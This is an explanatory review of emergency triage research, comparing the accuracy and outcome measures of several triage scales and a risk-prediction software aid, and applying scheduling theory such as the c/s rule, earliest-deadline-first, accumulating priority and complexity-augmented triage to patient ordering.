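In the largest study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente Northern California hospitals between 2016 and 2020. They wrote rules to compare each patient's triage level with the treatment and tests that followed, as shown in the electronic record. For example, a level 3 patient who went on to need a lifesaving treatment counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. By these rules, the nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients.

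| Study | What nurses assessed | Standard for the right level | Correct | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordi and colleagues | 30 written cases | Handbook's answers | 59.6% | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistry, in JournalFeed | 25 written cases | Published answers | 59% | 27.6% | 13.2% |
| Ivanov and colleagues | 729 real patients | Three clinicians reading the triage record | 59.8% | 19.8% | 20.4% |
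| Sax and colleagues | 5.3 million real patients | Treatment and tests that followed | 67.8% | 3.3% | 28.9% |

The Californian study and Ivanov and colleagues' study judged undertriage differently, so the lower rate in California does not mean that its nurses were six times as safe. Suppose a nurse puts a man with worrying chest pain in level 3, and his tests are normal. The three clinicians would call this undertriage, since the handbook puts such patients in level 2. Under the Californian rules it would count as correct, because he never needed a lifesaving treatment. Level 2 is for patients who might be in danger, and most of them turn out not to be. A study that judges triage only by outcomes will therefore miss cases in which a nurse took a risk and the patient happened to be fine.

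The overtriage figure is also hard to interpret. The rules judge level 2 patients by the number of resources they used, but the index does not. A man with suspected testicular torsion whose only test was an ultrasound would count as overtriaged, even though under the handbook he should be examined immediately. Sax and colleagues also left specialist consultations, stitches and urinary catheters out of the count because the records did not show them consistently. A patient correctly placed at level 4 because he needed only stitches would therefore count as having used no resources, and so as overtriaged. They counted the larger errors separately. About 7% of all visits were by patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources, and about 1% were serious cases of undertriage.

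That 1% still amounts to almost 58,000 visits. Of all the patients who needed critical treatment, the nurses had put only 66% in level 1 or 2. In the most common kind of undertriage, a level 3 patient later needed a powerful drug or similar treatment. In about half of the cases involving drugs, the drug was concentrated sugar solution for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Some may have been correctly assessed as stable and then got worse because they waited a long time without food. Sax and colleagues suggest that an earlier blood sugar check or a meal might have helped.

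After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be undertriaged. Undertriage rates differed threefold between hospitals, although all of them used the same version of the index.

The nurses put 61% of patients in level 3. In a waiting room of 20 people, about 12 would share that level, with no time limits to separate them. The written tests, by contrast, spread their cases almost evenly over the five levels. This gives a lot of weight to level 1, which fewer than 1% of the Californian patients received. With the Californian mix of levels, the Swiss nurses' scores would average about 68%, still well below the 77% to 94% from real triage.

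### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wandl and colleagues combined 27 studies with 510,777 patients. Nurses had assigned the high-urgency group, usually levels 1 and 2, to about 82% of the patients who died soon after arrival or went to intensive care. They had ranked the rest, about one in five, too low. Individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. Most were done at single university hospitals, which may partly explain why the average is higher than the 66% in Sax and colleagues' community hospitals. The two studies also defined critical illness differently. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 paper that proposes adding layers to triage, reports lower accuracy in its authors' own setting, where 63% of patients were put at the right level and 23.6% were undertriaged.

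Researchers have begun to apply the criteria of version 5. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of visits for behavioural health, defines the right level by the child's first vital signs, alertness and pain score as well as by later treatment and resources. This definition is closer to what a nurse can know at triage, and it would not penalise a nurse for taking severe pain seriously.

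The index is still less accurate for older patients. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 stays at one American university hospital between 2011 and 2019. The critical outcomes were death in hospital and admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The study measured how well the index separated patients with such an outcome from the rest, on the same scale as the ten-year Bonn study, where 0.5 is chance. The index scored 0.818 at ages 18 to 64 but only 0.754 at 80 and over. The oldest patients also had almost twice as many critical outcomes as expected from younger adults at the same levels. The algorithm has no separate vital-sign limits for older adults, so the nurse has to recognise that an 85-year-old with the same readings as a 40-year-old may be in much more danger.

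## What the scales predict when tested

Nobody can measure directly how urgent a patient was, because the cost of a delay is the difference between two outcomes:

cost of waiting = harm if seen late − harm if seen promptly

Each patient goes through only one of the two, so hospital records never contain the other. Researchers therefore compare triage levels with substitutes such as deaths, admissions and resource use.

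Comparing deaths across triage levels can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 patients have a condition that kills 5 of them if treated at once but 50 if treated after an hour's wait. The nurses recognise every case and assign level 1, and 5 patients die. Another 100 patients are near the end of life and come in with minor complaints. The nurses assign level 4, and 20 of these patients die of irreversible illnesses during their stay. A researcher who counted deaths by level would find four times as many at level 4 and might conclude that the nurses had ranked the groups backwards. But the ranking was right, because prompt treatment saved 45 people in the first group and could not have saved anyone in the second.

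Successful treatment can also hide triage mistakes. Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues (2023), in *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, give the example of a nurse who misses anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. If the patient still gets treatment in time, a study that measures only deaths and intensive care will not count the error.

Johansson and colleagues asked 18 Swedish triage experts what a fair test should measure instead. They voted on 68 possible outcomes, agreeing to accept 49 and reject seven. The accepted outcomes for level 1 include a surgically opened airway, a massive blood transfusion and bacterial meningitis. Those for level 2 include testicular torsion and open fractures.

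The experts rejected admission to a ward more firmly than any other measure, probably because many admissions are not time-critical. It is also the measure researchers have used most. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies, of which 47 used hospital admission, 13 used intensive care and only 12 used death in the emergency department.

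The Swedish list is a better standard, but it still has the original problem. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that early treatment may keep a patient with sepsis from going into shock, which would make a correct level 1 decision look wrong. None of the 49 outcomes concerns pain, and none applies to levels 3 to 5, where most patients are. For a boy with testicular torsion, the diagnosis indicates level 2 but the emergency operation indicates level 1, so the researchers suggest accepting either.

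### How the choice of outcome favours a scale

Researchers who judge the Emergency Severity Index by resource use are testing it on what nurses were trying to predict. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared three triage systems in six Dutch hospitals. In the two lowest levels of the index, 12% of patients had a blood test, against 34% in the two lowest Manchester levels. Van Wegen and colleagues note that low resource use is expected at the bottom of the index because of how it works. The 12% figure suggests that nurses predict tests fairly well, but it is little evidence of which patients could safely wait.

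Testing a scale against vital signs can create the same circularity. If researchers define a true level 1 patient by the pulse and breathing limits that the scale uses, the scale will almost always appear correct.

Early warning scores have an advantage when the outcome is death, because their designers wanted to detect patients at risk of dying. *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage* acknowledges that this affects its own results, because its outcomes reflect the severity of disease more than the need for urgent care. This advantage may also explain why the score tested in Merano outperformed the Manchester system only in predicting death within 30 days.

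Even a single scale predicts some outcomes better than others. In the ten-year Bonn study, Gräff and colleagues found that the Manchester levels predicted intensive care better than hospital admission, with scores of at least 0.83 for intensive care and 0.72 to 0.76 for admission.

### Two scales on the same cases

Christ and colleagues describe a study that applied the Canadian scale and version 3 of the Emergency Severity Index to the same 486 patients. The researchers correlated each patient's level on each scale with resource use, hospital admission and death in hospital. The strongest correlation was -0.54, between the index and resource use, and the weakest was -0.16, between the Canadian scale and death. The correlations are negative because level 1 is the most urgent. The researchers found no difference between the two scales on any of the three outcomes.

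A correlation of 0.54 is moderate. Squaring it gives 0.29, so the level accounted for roughly 29% of the variation in resource use, even though the index is meant to predict resources.

Correlations with rare events are small even when triage works well, so the much lower figure of 0.16 does not by itself show that triage worked poorly. Suppose that 10 of the 486 patients died and that all ten had been among 100 patients in levels 1 and 2. The correlation between being in those levels and dying would still be only 0.28. A sample of this size is also unlikely to reveal a difference in deaths between two scales.

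Christ and colleagues also describe a study in which four emergency doctors triaged 50 case files, first with the Australasian scale and then with the Manchester system. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.27 to 0.53 for the Australasian scale and from 0.31 to 0.63 for the Manchester system. The ranges overlap heavily, and the Manchester system may have benefited from coming second, because the doctors already knew the files.

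### How much of kappa belongs to the scale

Christ and colleagues' 2010 review reported kappas of 0.7 to 0.95 for the Canadian scale and the Emergency Severity Index, and 0.3 to 0.6 for the Australasian and Manchester scales. The scales are hard to rank from these ranges because the figures come from different studies with different nurses and cases. Many of the higher figures are also weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement.

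The ranges also leave out some low results in the review's own table. Swedish nurses without special training reached 0.46 with the Canadian scale, and doctors who used its children's version reached 0.39. An early kappa of 0.80 for the Emergency Severity Index came from two raters who also wrote the study.

Agreement between raters depended heavily on training and the form of the test cases. In one study of the Canadian scale, kappa was 0.55 after brief training and 0.65 after a second stage. When 167 nurses used the Australasian scale, kappa was 0.42 for written cases and 0.56 for cases shown on a computer with photographs. Another study tested the Canadian scale and the Emergency Severity Index on 200 written cases and found weighted kappas of 0.91 and 0.89. The older figures are therefore poor evidence that one scale is inherently more consistent than another.

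### A meta-analysis without an average

The studies in the 2019 review by Zachariasse and colleagues differed too much to be combined into a single estimate for each scale. The 66 studies covered 33 triage systems, 25 of which had only one published evaluation. The Emergency Severity Index had 22 evaluations, the Manchester system 15 and the Canadian scale 13. The Australasian scale, the oldest of the four, had three, too few for the main comparison.

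Among adults who went to intensive care, nurses had put between 58% and 88% in one of the two most urgent levels. Among adults who went home, nurses had put between 64% and 98% in a less urgent level. Results varied so much within each scale that no scale was clearly better. For example, nurses had put between 21% and 79% of intensive care patients in Manchester level 1. Differences between hospitals may matter more than differences between scales, but there were too few studies to test the effects of patient numbers or case mix properly.

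Thirteen of the studies compared two or more systems directly. Most had a high risk of bias, often because the same nurse triaged each patient with both systems. A nurse who has just put a patient in level 2 on one scale may be inclined to do the same on the other, which would make the scales look more alike than they are. Two studies of adults found the Manchester system and the Emergency Severity Index largely similar. In one, the Manchester system undertriaged 8.3% of patients and the index 13.5%, but the Manchester system overtriaged more.

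Kevin Mackway-Jones, who co-wrote the Manchester manual, is also an author of the review. Its conclusion does not favour his system.

### Nearly 700,000 Dutch visits

van Wegen and colleagues reached a firmer conclusion in 2025. They analysed 696,518 visits between 2017 and 2022 to hospitals that used the Manchester system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Netherlands Triage Standard, and concluded that the index may be better at separating high from low urgency. Each patient was triaged with only one system, so this is a comparison of different patients.

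The researchers give mortality in the lowest levels (4 and 5 combined) as 0.8% for the index and 6.3% for the Manchester system. These are the shares of all hospital deaths that came from those levels, not the risk of death for a patient placed there. The table shows both measures, along with other figures calculated from the researchers' counts.

| | Manchester | Emergency Severity Index |
|---|---|---|
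| Patients in the lowest levels | 29% | 13% |
| Share of all hospital deaths that came from the lowest levels | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Hospital deaths per 1,000 patients in the lowest levels | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lowest-level patients admitted to the same hospital | 19% | 7% |
| Patients who died in hospital whom nurses had put in level 1 or 2 | 60% | 62% |
| Intensive care patients whom nurses had put in level 1 or 2 | 84% | 83% |

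Patients in the lowest levels of the index had an even lower death rate, about a third of the Manchester rate. They were also younger, with a median age of 36 against 46. After adjusting for age, sex, main complaint and type of hospital, the researchers found that the odds of death and admission rose more steeply across the levels of the index than across Manchester's. However, they compared each level with the lowest one. If a scale puts only the safest patients in its lowest level, every other level will look risky by comparison, even if the scale sorts the remaining patients no better.

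The two systems placed similar shares of the patients who later died in hospital in levels 1 and 2, the most urgent. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, calculated these shares as 60% under the Manchester system and 58% under the index, although the original counts give 62% for the index. Both systems placed about four in ten of the patients who died in less urgent levels. Under the index, nearly all of those patients were in level 3. That level held 69% of all patients under the index and 50% under the Manchester system.

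The index therefore seems better at identifying people who can safely go to a fast track. It does so by leaving a larger and more mixed group in the middle. All the data on the index came from one hospital with two emergency departments, so the study cannot fully separate the scale's effect from the hospital's.

### Does the level predict a doctor's time?

For a queue with few doctors, the number of minutes each patient needs matters more than the number of resources.

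*Time Motion Analysis of Emergency Physician Workload in Urgent Care Settings* measured this directly. In the summer of 2022, research assistants followed 37 doctors through 65 shifts in the urgent care area of an Ottawa hospital and timed their work on 1,204 patients. The table compares the average minutes per patient with those the paper reports from an earlier Canadian study, based on 2003 data.

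| Canadian level | Walk-in patients, Ottawa, 2022 | All emergency patients, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6 | 39 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 26 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 15 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 11 |

In Ottawa, only level 5 differed from the others by more than chance would explain, and its patients took just four minutes less of a doctor's time than those at level 2. Doctors who typed their notes spent two minutes longer on them per patient than those who dictated, which is about half the difference between levels 2 and 5. Times also varied a lot from patient to patient. When a senior doctor saw the patient without a trainee, the average was 28 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 15.

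The 2003 figures show a much stronger relationship, with level 2 patients taking three and a half times as long as level 5 patients. The two studies are compatible because the Ottawa urgent care area took patients who did not need heart monitoring or much nursing, so it had no level 1 patients and the most demanding level 2 patients were elsewhere. The level probably still gives some indication of a doctor's workload across a whole department, but it gives very little within a group already selected as manageable. A doctor who wanted to see the quickest cases first would need a separate estimate for each patient.

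Both studies measured doctors' time only. A patient may need ten minutes from a doctor and two hours from a nurse.

### Does a shorter wait change the outcome?

If the levels identify patients for whom time matters, seeing those patients sooner should help them. In August 2022, a children's emergency department in Taoyuan, Taiwan, introduced an alarm that made it possible to look for this effect. Whenever a nurse assigned level 1 on Taiwan's five-level scale, a red light flashed in the doctors' consultation area until someone opened the child's chart.

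Chang, Shih and Lee (2026), in *Association of a Triage-Based Emergency Alarm System with Waiting Times*, compared the four months before the alarm with the three months after it, matching visits by age group, sex and whether an extra doctor was on duty. The median wait at level 1 fell from 11.0 to 8.2 minutes. At level 2, it went from 12.4 to 11.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance, so the alarm does not seem to have delayed the next most urgent group.

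The recorded waits ended when the doctor's first assessment appeared in the electronic record, which may be later than the doctor's arrival at the bedside. Opening the chart turned off the light, so the alarm may have led doctors to start the record sooner without reaching the child any sooner. The number of level 1 patients also fell, from 9.7 a day before the alarm to about 7.5 after it, which could have shortened their waits anyway.

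Such records can be misleading. *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (Selva‐Medrano, Laredo‐Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 493,211 visits to a hospital in Albacete, Spain. According to the records, doctors met the time target for only 24% of level 1 patients and 15% of level 2 patients, the two most urgent groups, compared with 74% to 90% at the other levels. The researchers think it more likely that staff treated these patients first and wrote the notes later than that the hospital neglected them.

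The Taiwanese study found no clear benefit to patients. Among matched groups of children who went to intensive care or whom doctors planned to send there, five died in the department before the alarm and two after, a difference that chance could easily explain. More children were admitted after the change, which may reflect a different mix of illnesses. With so few deaths, the study could not have detected a modest benefit, so it remains unclear whether three minutes matter at level 1. The study provides no evidence on whether 30 minutes matter at level 3.

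### Software that ranks patients by predicted risk

None of the four scales ranks patients by severity alone. The closest tool in use is software that estimates each patient's chance of a serious outcome. *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), an article in the American College of Emergency Physicians' magazine, ACEP Now, argues that the Emergency Severity Index gives little consideration to the risk of harm in levels 3 to 5, and that software that calculates this risk could fill the gap.

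*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such program works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and means of arrival to predict three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery (within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department), and admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery exceeds a threshold, the program recommends level 1 or 2. For other patients, the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it within seconds, and may choose another level.

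Three emergency departments in one American health system began using the program between 2021 and 2023. Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at each site. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 24% to 35%, while the share in level 3 fell from 49% to 40%, so more patients could use the fast track. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 minutes of that drop to the program after adjusting for other changes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff.

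These are useful gains if the patients moved to levels 4 and 5 were safe there, but the analysis measured only time and money, not harm. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the program, and three of its authors, including Levin, work for the program's maker, Danaher.

The program also doesn't measure the harm that waiting would cause. It predicts risk under the usual care, because it learns from what happened to earlier patients after doctors had treated them. If most people with a severe allergic reaction got adrenaline at once and went home, the records would link that complaint with good outcomes, even though a delay could be fatal. Abnormal vital signs would still raise the predicted risk for many such patients, and nurses can overrule the program.

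Some urgent cases fit the program well. The boy with testicular torsion is unlikely to die, but he may need surgery within hours, which is one of the three outcomes. A patient with a broken wrist and severe pain fits it badly, because none of the outcomes concerns pain and the listed inputs don't include a pain score. For levels 3 to 5, the program relies on the chance of hospital admission, the measure that the Swedish experts rejected most firmly.

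Researchers can test such software more rigorously by randomising whether the person ranking patients sees its predictions. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, used this design at two Swedish ambulance dispatch sites. When there were too few free ambulances for the patients who needed one, nurses ranked low-priority patients either with a risk score or in the usual way. The main outcome depended on which patient got the first available ambulance. The design avoids making patients wait longer just for a study, but researchers still have to decide who should have gone first.

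### Which criterion has been tested against what

The table sets three ways of ranking patients against the outcomes in these studies. A dash marks a combination that none of them tested.

| Basis of the ranking | Death or intensive care | Tests and treatments used | Doctor's time | Harm caused by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and symptoms linked to a time limit (Australasian, Manchester, Canadian) | Manchester levels 1 and 2 included 60% of hospital deaths and 84% of intensive care patients (van Wegen and colleagues) | Canadian scale no different from the Emergency Severity Index in 486 patients (Christ and colleagues) | Only four minutes between Canadian levels 2 and 5 among walk-in patients | — |
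| Danger first, then number of resources (Emergency Severity Index) | Levels 1 and 2 included 62% of hospital deaths and 83% of intensive care patients (van Wegen and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.54, with an outcome that the index itself tries to predict (Christ and colleagues) | — | — |
| Predicted risk (software) | Used to set levels 1 and 2, but the before-and-after analysis did not measure harm (Levin and colleagues) | — | —; total stay fell by about 16 minutes (Levin and colleagues) | — |

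## Adding expected effort to urgency: scheduling rules and complexity-based triage

Scheduling theory is the mathematical study of the order in which to do jobs. It can treat each waiting patient as a job with a harm per minute of delay (c), a deadline (d) and a service time (s), which is the minutes of work the job takes.

The deadline corresponds to maximum waiting time, and the service time to resource need, measured in minutes of whatever is scarcest, often a doctor's time. Harm per minute (c) is closer to urgency than to severity. The patient with terminal cancer, for example, is severely ill but has a fairly low c, because prompt treatment can change little.

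### Dividing harm by effort

Suppose patients X and Y are waiting and one doctor is free. Delay costs X 6 units of harm a minute and Y 3 units, but X takes 30 minutes to treat and Y takes 5. If the harm continues until treatment is complete, the totals are:

X first: 6 × 30 + 3 × 35 = 285

Y first: 3 × 5 + 6 × 35 = 225

Y should go first, even though each minute of delay does twice as much harm to X as to Y. Seeing X first makes Y wait an extra 30 minutes and adds 90 units of harm, while seeing Y first makes X wait an extra 5 minutes and adds 30.

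The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a longer queue. If the doctor reaches them at time t, their combined cost is:

1 before 2: c₁(t + s₁) + c₂(t + s₁ + s₂)

2 before 1: c₂(t + s₂) + c₁(t + s₁ + s₂)

The first total minus the second is c₂s₁ − c₁s₂, so job 2 should go first whenever c₂/s₂ is larger than c₁/s₁. The swap doesn't affect the other jobs, because the pair takes the same time in either order. Any queue that is not in falling order of c/s has at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the queue in falling order of c/s, which therefore has the lowest total. The lecture notes *Reductions among Scheduling Problems; Single Machine Environments* (2009) give this proof, and Skutella's *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound* credits the theorem to Smith (1956).

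In the example, c/s is 0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y. If all jobs take equally long, the rule ranks them by harm per minute, and if all are equally harmful to delay, it puts the shortest first. Triage scales count the wait only until treatment starts, which removes c × s from the cost of each job. Here that takes 195 off the total whichever patient goes first, so the ranking stays the same. The totals become 90 with X first and 30 with Y first.

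The proof assumes that everyone is already waiting, that service times are known and that harm grows at a constant rate. The last assumption is doubtful for many patients. A twisted testicle may survive a short delay but be lost after a long one, so no single value of c describes the whole wait.

### Earliest deadline first

If each job has a deadline, an obvious rule is to serve the job with the earliest deadline first. According to the lecture slides *Simple Dispatch Rules*, this meets every deadline if any order can, as long as all the jobs are present at the start. If some deadlines must be missed, the rule minimises the largest lateness, which is the most any job overruns its deadline.

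Swapping neighbouring jobs proves this too. Suppose a job with a later deadline comes just before one with an earlier deadline. Swapping them makes the job with the earlier deadline finish sooner. The other job now finishes when that job used to, but its deadline is later, so it is less late than that job was before the swap.

The rule uses deadlines for finishing jobs, whereas triage limits how long patients wait for treatment to start. Adding the expected treatment time to a starting limit gives a finishing deadline, so effort affects the order of treatment. Suppose patient A must start within 10 minutes and needs 30 minutes of treatment, while patient B must start within 12 minutes and needs 5. Treating A first because of the shorter limit makes B start 18 minutes late. The finishing deadlines are 40 minutes for A and 17 for B, so B should go first, and then both start on time.

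Under overload, the rule can make many patients late. Suppose one patient needs 30 minutes of treatment and has a deadline at minute 30, while three others need 10 minutes each and have deadlines at minutes 31, 32 and 33. Serving the earliest deadline first treats the long case on time and makes the other three late, by up to 27 minutes. Treating the three short cases first makes only the long case late, by 30 minutes. The rule therefore reduces the maximum lateness by 3 minutes but misses two more deadlines. It also ignores c, so the order would be the same if the long case were a repeat prescription and the others were heart attacks.

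New arrivals cause a further difficulty. *Simple Dispatch Rules* gives an example in which one job is present at minute 0, takes five minutes and is due at minute 11. A second job will arrive at minute 4, takes one minute and is due at minute 6. If a third one-minute job arrives at minute 5 and is also due at minute 6, the server can meet all three deadlines only by staying idle for the first four minutes. If the third job instead arrives at minute 6 and is due at minute 7, the server must start the first job immediately. The two situations look identical at minute 0, so no rule based only on the current queue can meet every deadline in both. Allowing interruptions solves this particular problem, because the server can then start the first job, pause it when the others arrive and still finish everything on time in either case.

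### Choosing which deadlines to miss

Suppose that each job does a fixed amount of harm if it misses its deadline, however late it is, and the aim is to minimise the total harm. Heeger and Hermelin (2024), in *Minimizing the Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs is W[1]-hard*, note that this problem was among the first 21 that Richard Karp showed to be NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time. If all the jobs share one deadline, the problem is the same as choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack.

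There is always a best schedule that does the on-time jobs first, in order of deadline, and leaves the late ones until the end. The hard part is deciding which deadlines to miss. Once someone has done that, earliest deadline first is the correct rule for the remaining jobs.

Although this scheduling problem is formally classed as hard, solving it for a waiting room takes little computation. A method that Lawler and Moore published in 1969 takes roughly as many steps as the number of jobs times the latest deadline, or about 2,400 steps for 20 patients with deadlines within 120 minutes. *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs* (Jansen, Schumacher and Wambsganz, 2026) presents a faster version, but for one server it helps only when there are more jobs than units of time before the last deadline. The method is difficult to apply in a hospital because nobody knows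 the harm of each missed deadline, new patients keep arriving, and staff cannot abandon a patient whose deadline has passed.

A department might instead care most about its few worst delays. *The k-Sum Lateness Problem on a Single Machine* (Arancibia-Castillo and Soto, 2026) studies how to minimise the sum of the k largest latenesses. Earliest deadline first is best when k is 1, and shortest job first is best when k equals the number of jobs. For values in between, there may be a better order than either rule gives. In one example from the paper, two jobs take 10 minutes each and are due at minute 7, and a third takes 9 minutes and is due at minute 8. The two largest latenesses total 34 minutes under either rule, but 33 if the 9-minute job goes in the middle, an order that neither rule would produce.

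### Priority that grows with waiting

Like a fixed triage level, a fixed c/s score can leave the patients at the bottom waiting indefinitely.

In 1964 Leonard Kleinrock proposed a queue in which everyone starts with no priority and gains it steadily while waiting, faster in the more urgent classes. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, extended his analysis from average waits to the whole spread of waits, because hospital targets concern the share of patients seen in time. A patient's priority is:

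priority = rate for the patient's class × time waited

Suppose level 4 patients gain one point a minute and level 5 patients half a point. A level 5 patient who has waited an hour has 30 points. A level 4 patient who arrives then catches up an hour later, when both have 60. Level 4 patients can still overtake level 5 patients, but only half as often as they would under strict priority.

If a manager sets each rate at one divided by the waiting limit, the score is the share of the limit that the patient has used up. When a doctor became free, the 70-year-old with abdominal pain had waited 25 of his 30 minutes, and the woman with the sprained ankle had waited 58 of her 60. Their scores are 0.83 and 0.97, so she goes first, though whether she should is a separate clinical question. The score keeps rising after the limit, so it can still rank patients when everyone is overdue, which a simple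 count of missed targets cannot do.

Stanford and colleagues tested the idea on an imaginary clinic with one doctor, treatments averaging 10 minutes, and one level 4 and one level 5 patient arriving every 25 minutes on average. The doctor is busy 80% of the time. The Canadian targets are to see 85% of level 4 patients within an hour and 80% of level 5 patients within two. The clinic meets both if level 5 patients gain priority at slightly less than half the level 4 rate, or more slowly. Almost any rate meets the level 5 target, so the example is weak evidence against strict priority. It is more useful for showing that a better order can't make up for missing capacity. With 12.5% more arrivals, which keep the doctor busy 90% of the time, no rate meets both targets.

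Waiting can also change which class a patient belongs to. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models a department in which less urgent patients may deteriorate. If staff move these patients into the urgent class when they deteriorate, giving that class more priority can shorten waits for both groups, since some patients who start as less urgent later benefit from the priority. Without reclassification, shortening one group's waits lengthens the other's. In the model, however, the extra priority also means that the department is full more often and has to redirect more new patients elsewhere.

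### How four Vancouver departments choose

The Canadian guidelines set targets for each level but do not specify exactly which patient to take next. *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2019) studied how staff made that choice in more than 186,000 admissions to the four largest emergency departments in the Vancouver area between April 2013 and November 2014. A chief nurse or an administrator usually decided. Each time a doctor could take a new patient, the researchers compared the patient chosen with everyone left waiting. They analysed only levels 2 and 3.

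Staff often departed from a simple ranking by level and waiting time. When level 2 and level 3 patients were both waiting, staff chose one from level 3 in 57% of cases. Level 3 patients were about three times as numerous, so this does not mean that staff preferred them. In one department, the odds of being chosen were about four and a half times as high for an average level 2 patient as for a level 3 patient who had arrived at the same moment. Within level 3, staff passed over the longest-waiting patient 53% of the time.

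To explain these choices, Ding and colleagues used Van Mieghem's 1995 generalisation of the c/s rule, which replaces the constant c with the rate at which harm is growing at that moment. They estimated which curve of harm over waiting time best matched the staff's decisions. This curve describes how harmful staff seemed to think waiting was, not how much harm it did.

In all four departments, priority rose steeply with waiting time at first and then almost levelled off. The change came after an average of 13 minutes at level 2 and 19 minutes at level 3. Each extra minute raised a level 2 patient's odds of being chosen by 16% to 35% before that point and by at most 0.2% after it. For level 3, the later increase was 0.5% to 0.9% a minute, which still adds up over an hour.

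The researchers suspect that the targets caused the bend, because choosing an overdue patient no longer improves the share seen on time. At level 2 the bend is, on average, close to the 15-minute target, but at level 3 it came 10 to 12 minutes before the 30-minute target in every department. The departments had no financial incentive to meet the targets, and the study had no comparison group without targets. A simpler explanation could be that patients whom staff pass over for a long time tend to look comfortable. The researchers controlled for the recorded medical condition and checked for unrecorded differences between patients, but they acknowledge that other incentives might explain the pattern.

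The researchers found no strong evidence that staff considered expected treatment time. Models that ignored it fitted the choices best in all four departments, although in one the margin was tiny. Doctors told the researchers that whoever chooses the next patient may be unable to judge how complex a case is, and that the Canadian scale offers no guidance on it. The one exception was near the end of a doctor's shift, when staff were more likely to pick an easier case, probably so that the doctor could go home on time. The researchers left these choices out of the main analysis.

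### Complexity-augmented triage

The idea of giving quick cases some preference is at least a century old. A 1917 manual on war wounds advised that an urgent but slow case might have to wait, because surgeons could treat a dozen others, almost as urgent, in the same time. *Complexity-Augmented Triage* (Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, 2014) shows how an emergency department could apply this principle.

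Under complexity-based triage, the nurse would also judge whether a patient will need more than one interaction with a doctor, such as a procedure, an investigation or a consultation. This takes seconds. Patients who will are "complex", and the rest are "simple". The nurse would make this judgment only for level 2 and 3 patients in the main treatment area, who made up about 80% of patients at the University of Michigan's emergency department.

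In the model, patients suffer adverse events, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, at random moments but at an average rate that depends on their type. This rate plays the part of c. Earlier researchers had proved that the c/s rule remains the best policy when jobs arrive at random, even compared with policies that keep the server idle in case something more important comes in. Saghafian and colleagues therefore rank patients in the waiting room by:

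rate of adverse events ÷ average time in treatment

Doctors often have several patients in treatment rooms at once, some of them away for tests. The researchers rank the available patients by multiplying the rate of adverse events by the chance that the next visit will be the last, then dividing by the average length of a visit.

They expect both formulas to produce the same order in most hospitals: urgent simple, urgent complex, non-urgent simple, non-urgent complex. Urgency comes first, and effort decides only between patients of the same urgency. This order depends on how long patients take and how often they have adverse events. If complex patients take twice as long as simple ones, urgent complex patients should precede non-urgent simple ones only if their rate of adverse events is more than twice as high.

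Nurses will mislabel some patients, so the formulas use the average for everyone who receives a label. Suppose truly urgent patients have adverse events at four times the rate of non-urgent patients. If a tenth of the patients in each labelled group belong in the other, the group averages are 3.7 and 1.3 times the non-urgent rate. The errors narrow the gap but leave the order unchanged. Earlier studies put the error rate at 9% to 15% for urgency and 17% for complexity.

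The researchers then simulated a department with 22 beds and four doctors, using a year of arrivals at the Michigan hospital. They assumed error rates of 10% for urgency and 17% for complexity. The table shows the improvement over triage by urgency alone.

| Simulated department | Fewer adverse events | Shorter average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 9.4% | 7.6% (36 minutes) |
| Doctors choose at random among patients already in rooms | 7.9% | 7.0% |
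| Three doctors instead of four at quiet times | 11.5% | 11.0% |
| 40 beds, three doctors and faster tests, so more patients to choose from | 13.1% | 9.1% |

Most of the gain in the main case came from how patients were ordered in the waiting room, since the gain largely remained when doctors chose patients at random afterwards. The method still helped when nurses misjudged complexity 25% of the time. Classifying a complex patient as simple did slightly more damage than the reverse, because it makes many people wait behind a long case, while the opposite mistake delays one person.

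These promising results come from a computer model. The Michigan hospital did not classify patients by complexity, so the researchers took the share of complex patients (49%) from another study. They relied on a doctor's estimate that adverse events become 60% less frequent once a patient is in a room. The model also assumes that adverse events occur at a constant rate, so it leaves out patients whose danger rises sharply after a certain time. The two main results are averages, and non-urgent complex patients, who always come last, could wait longer than before.

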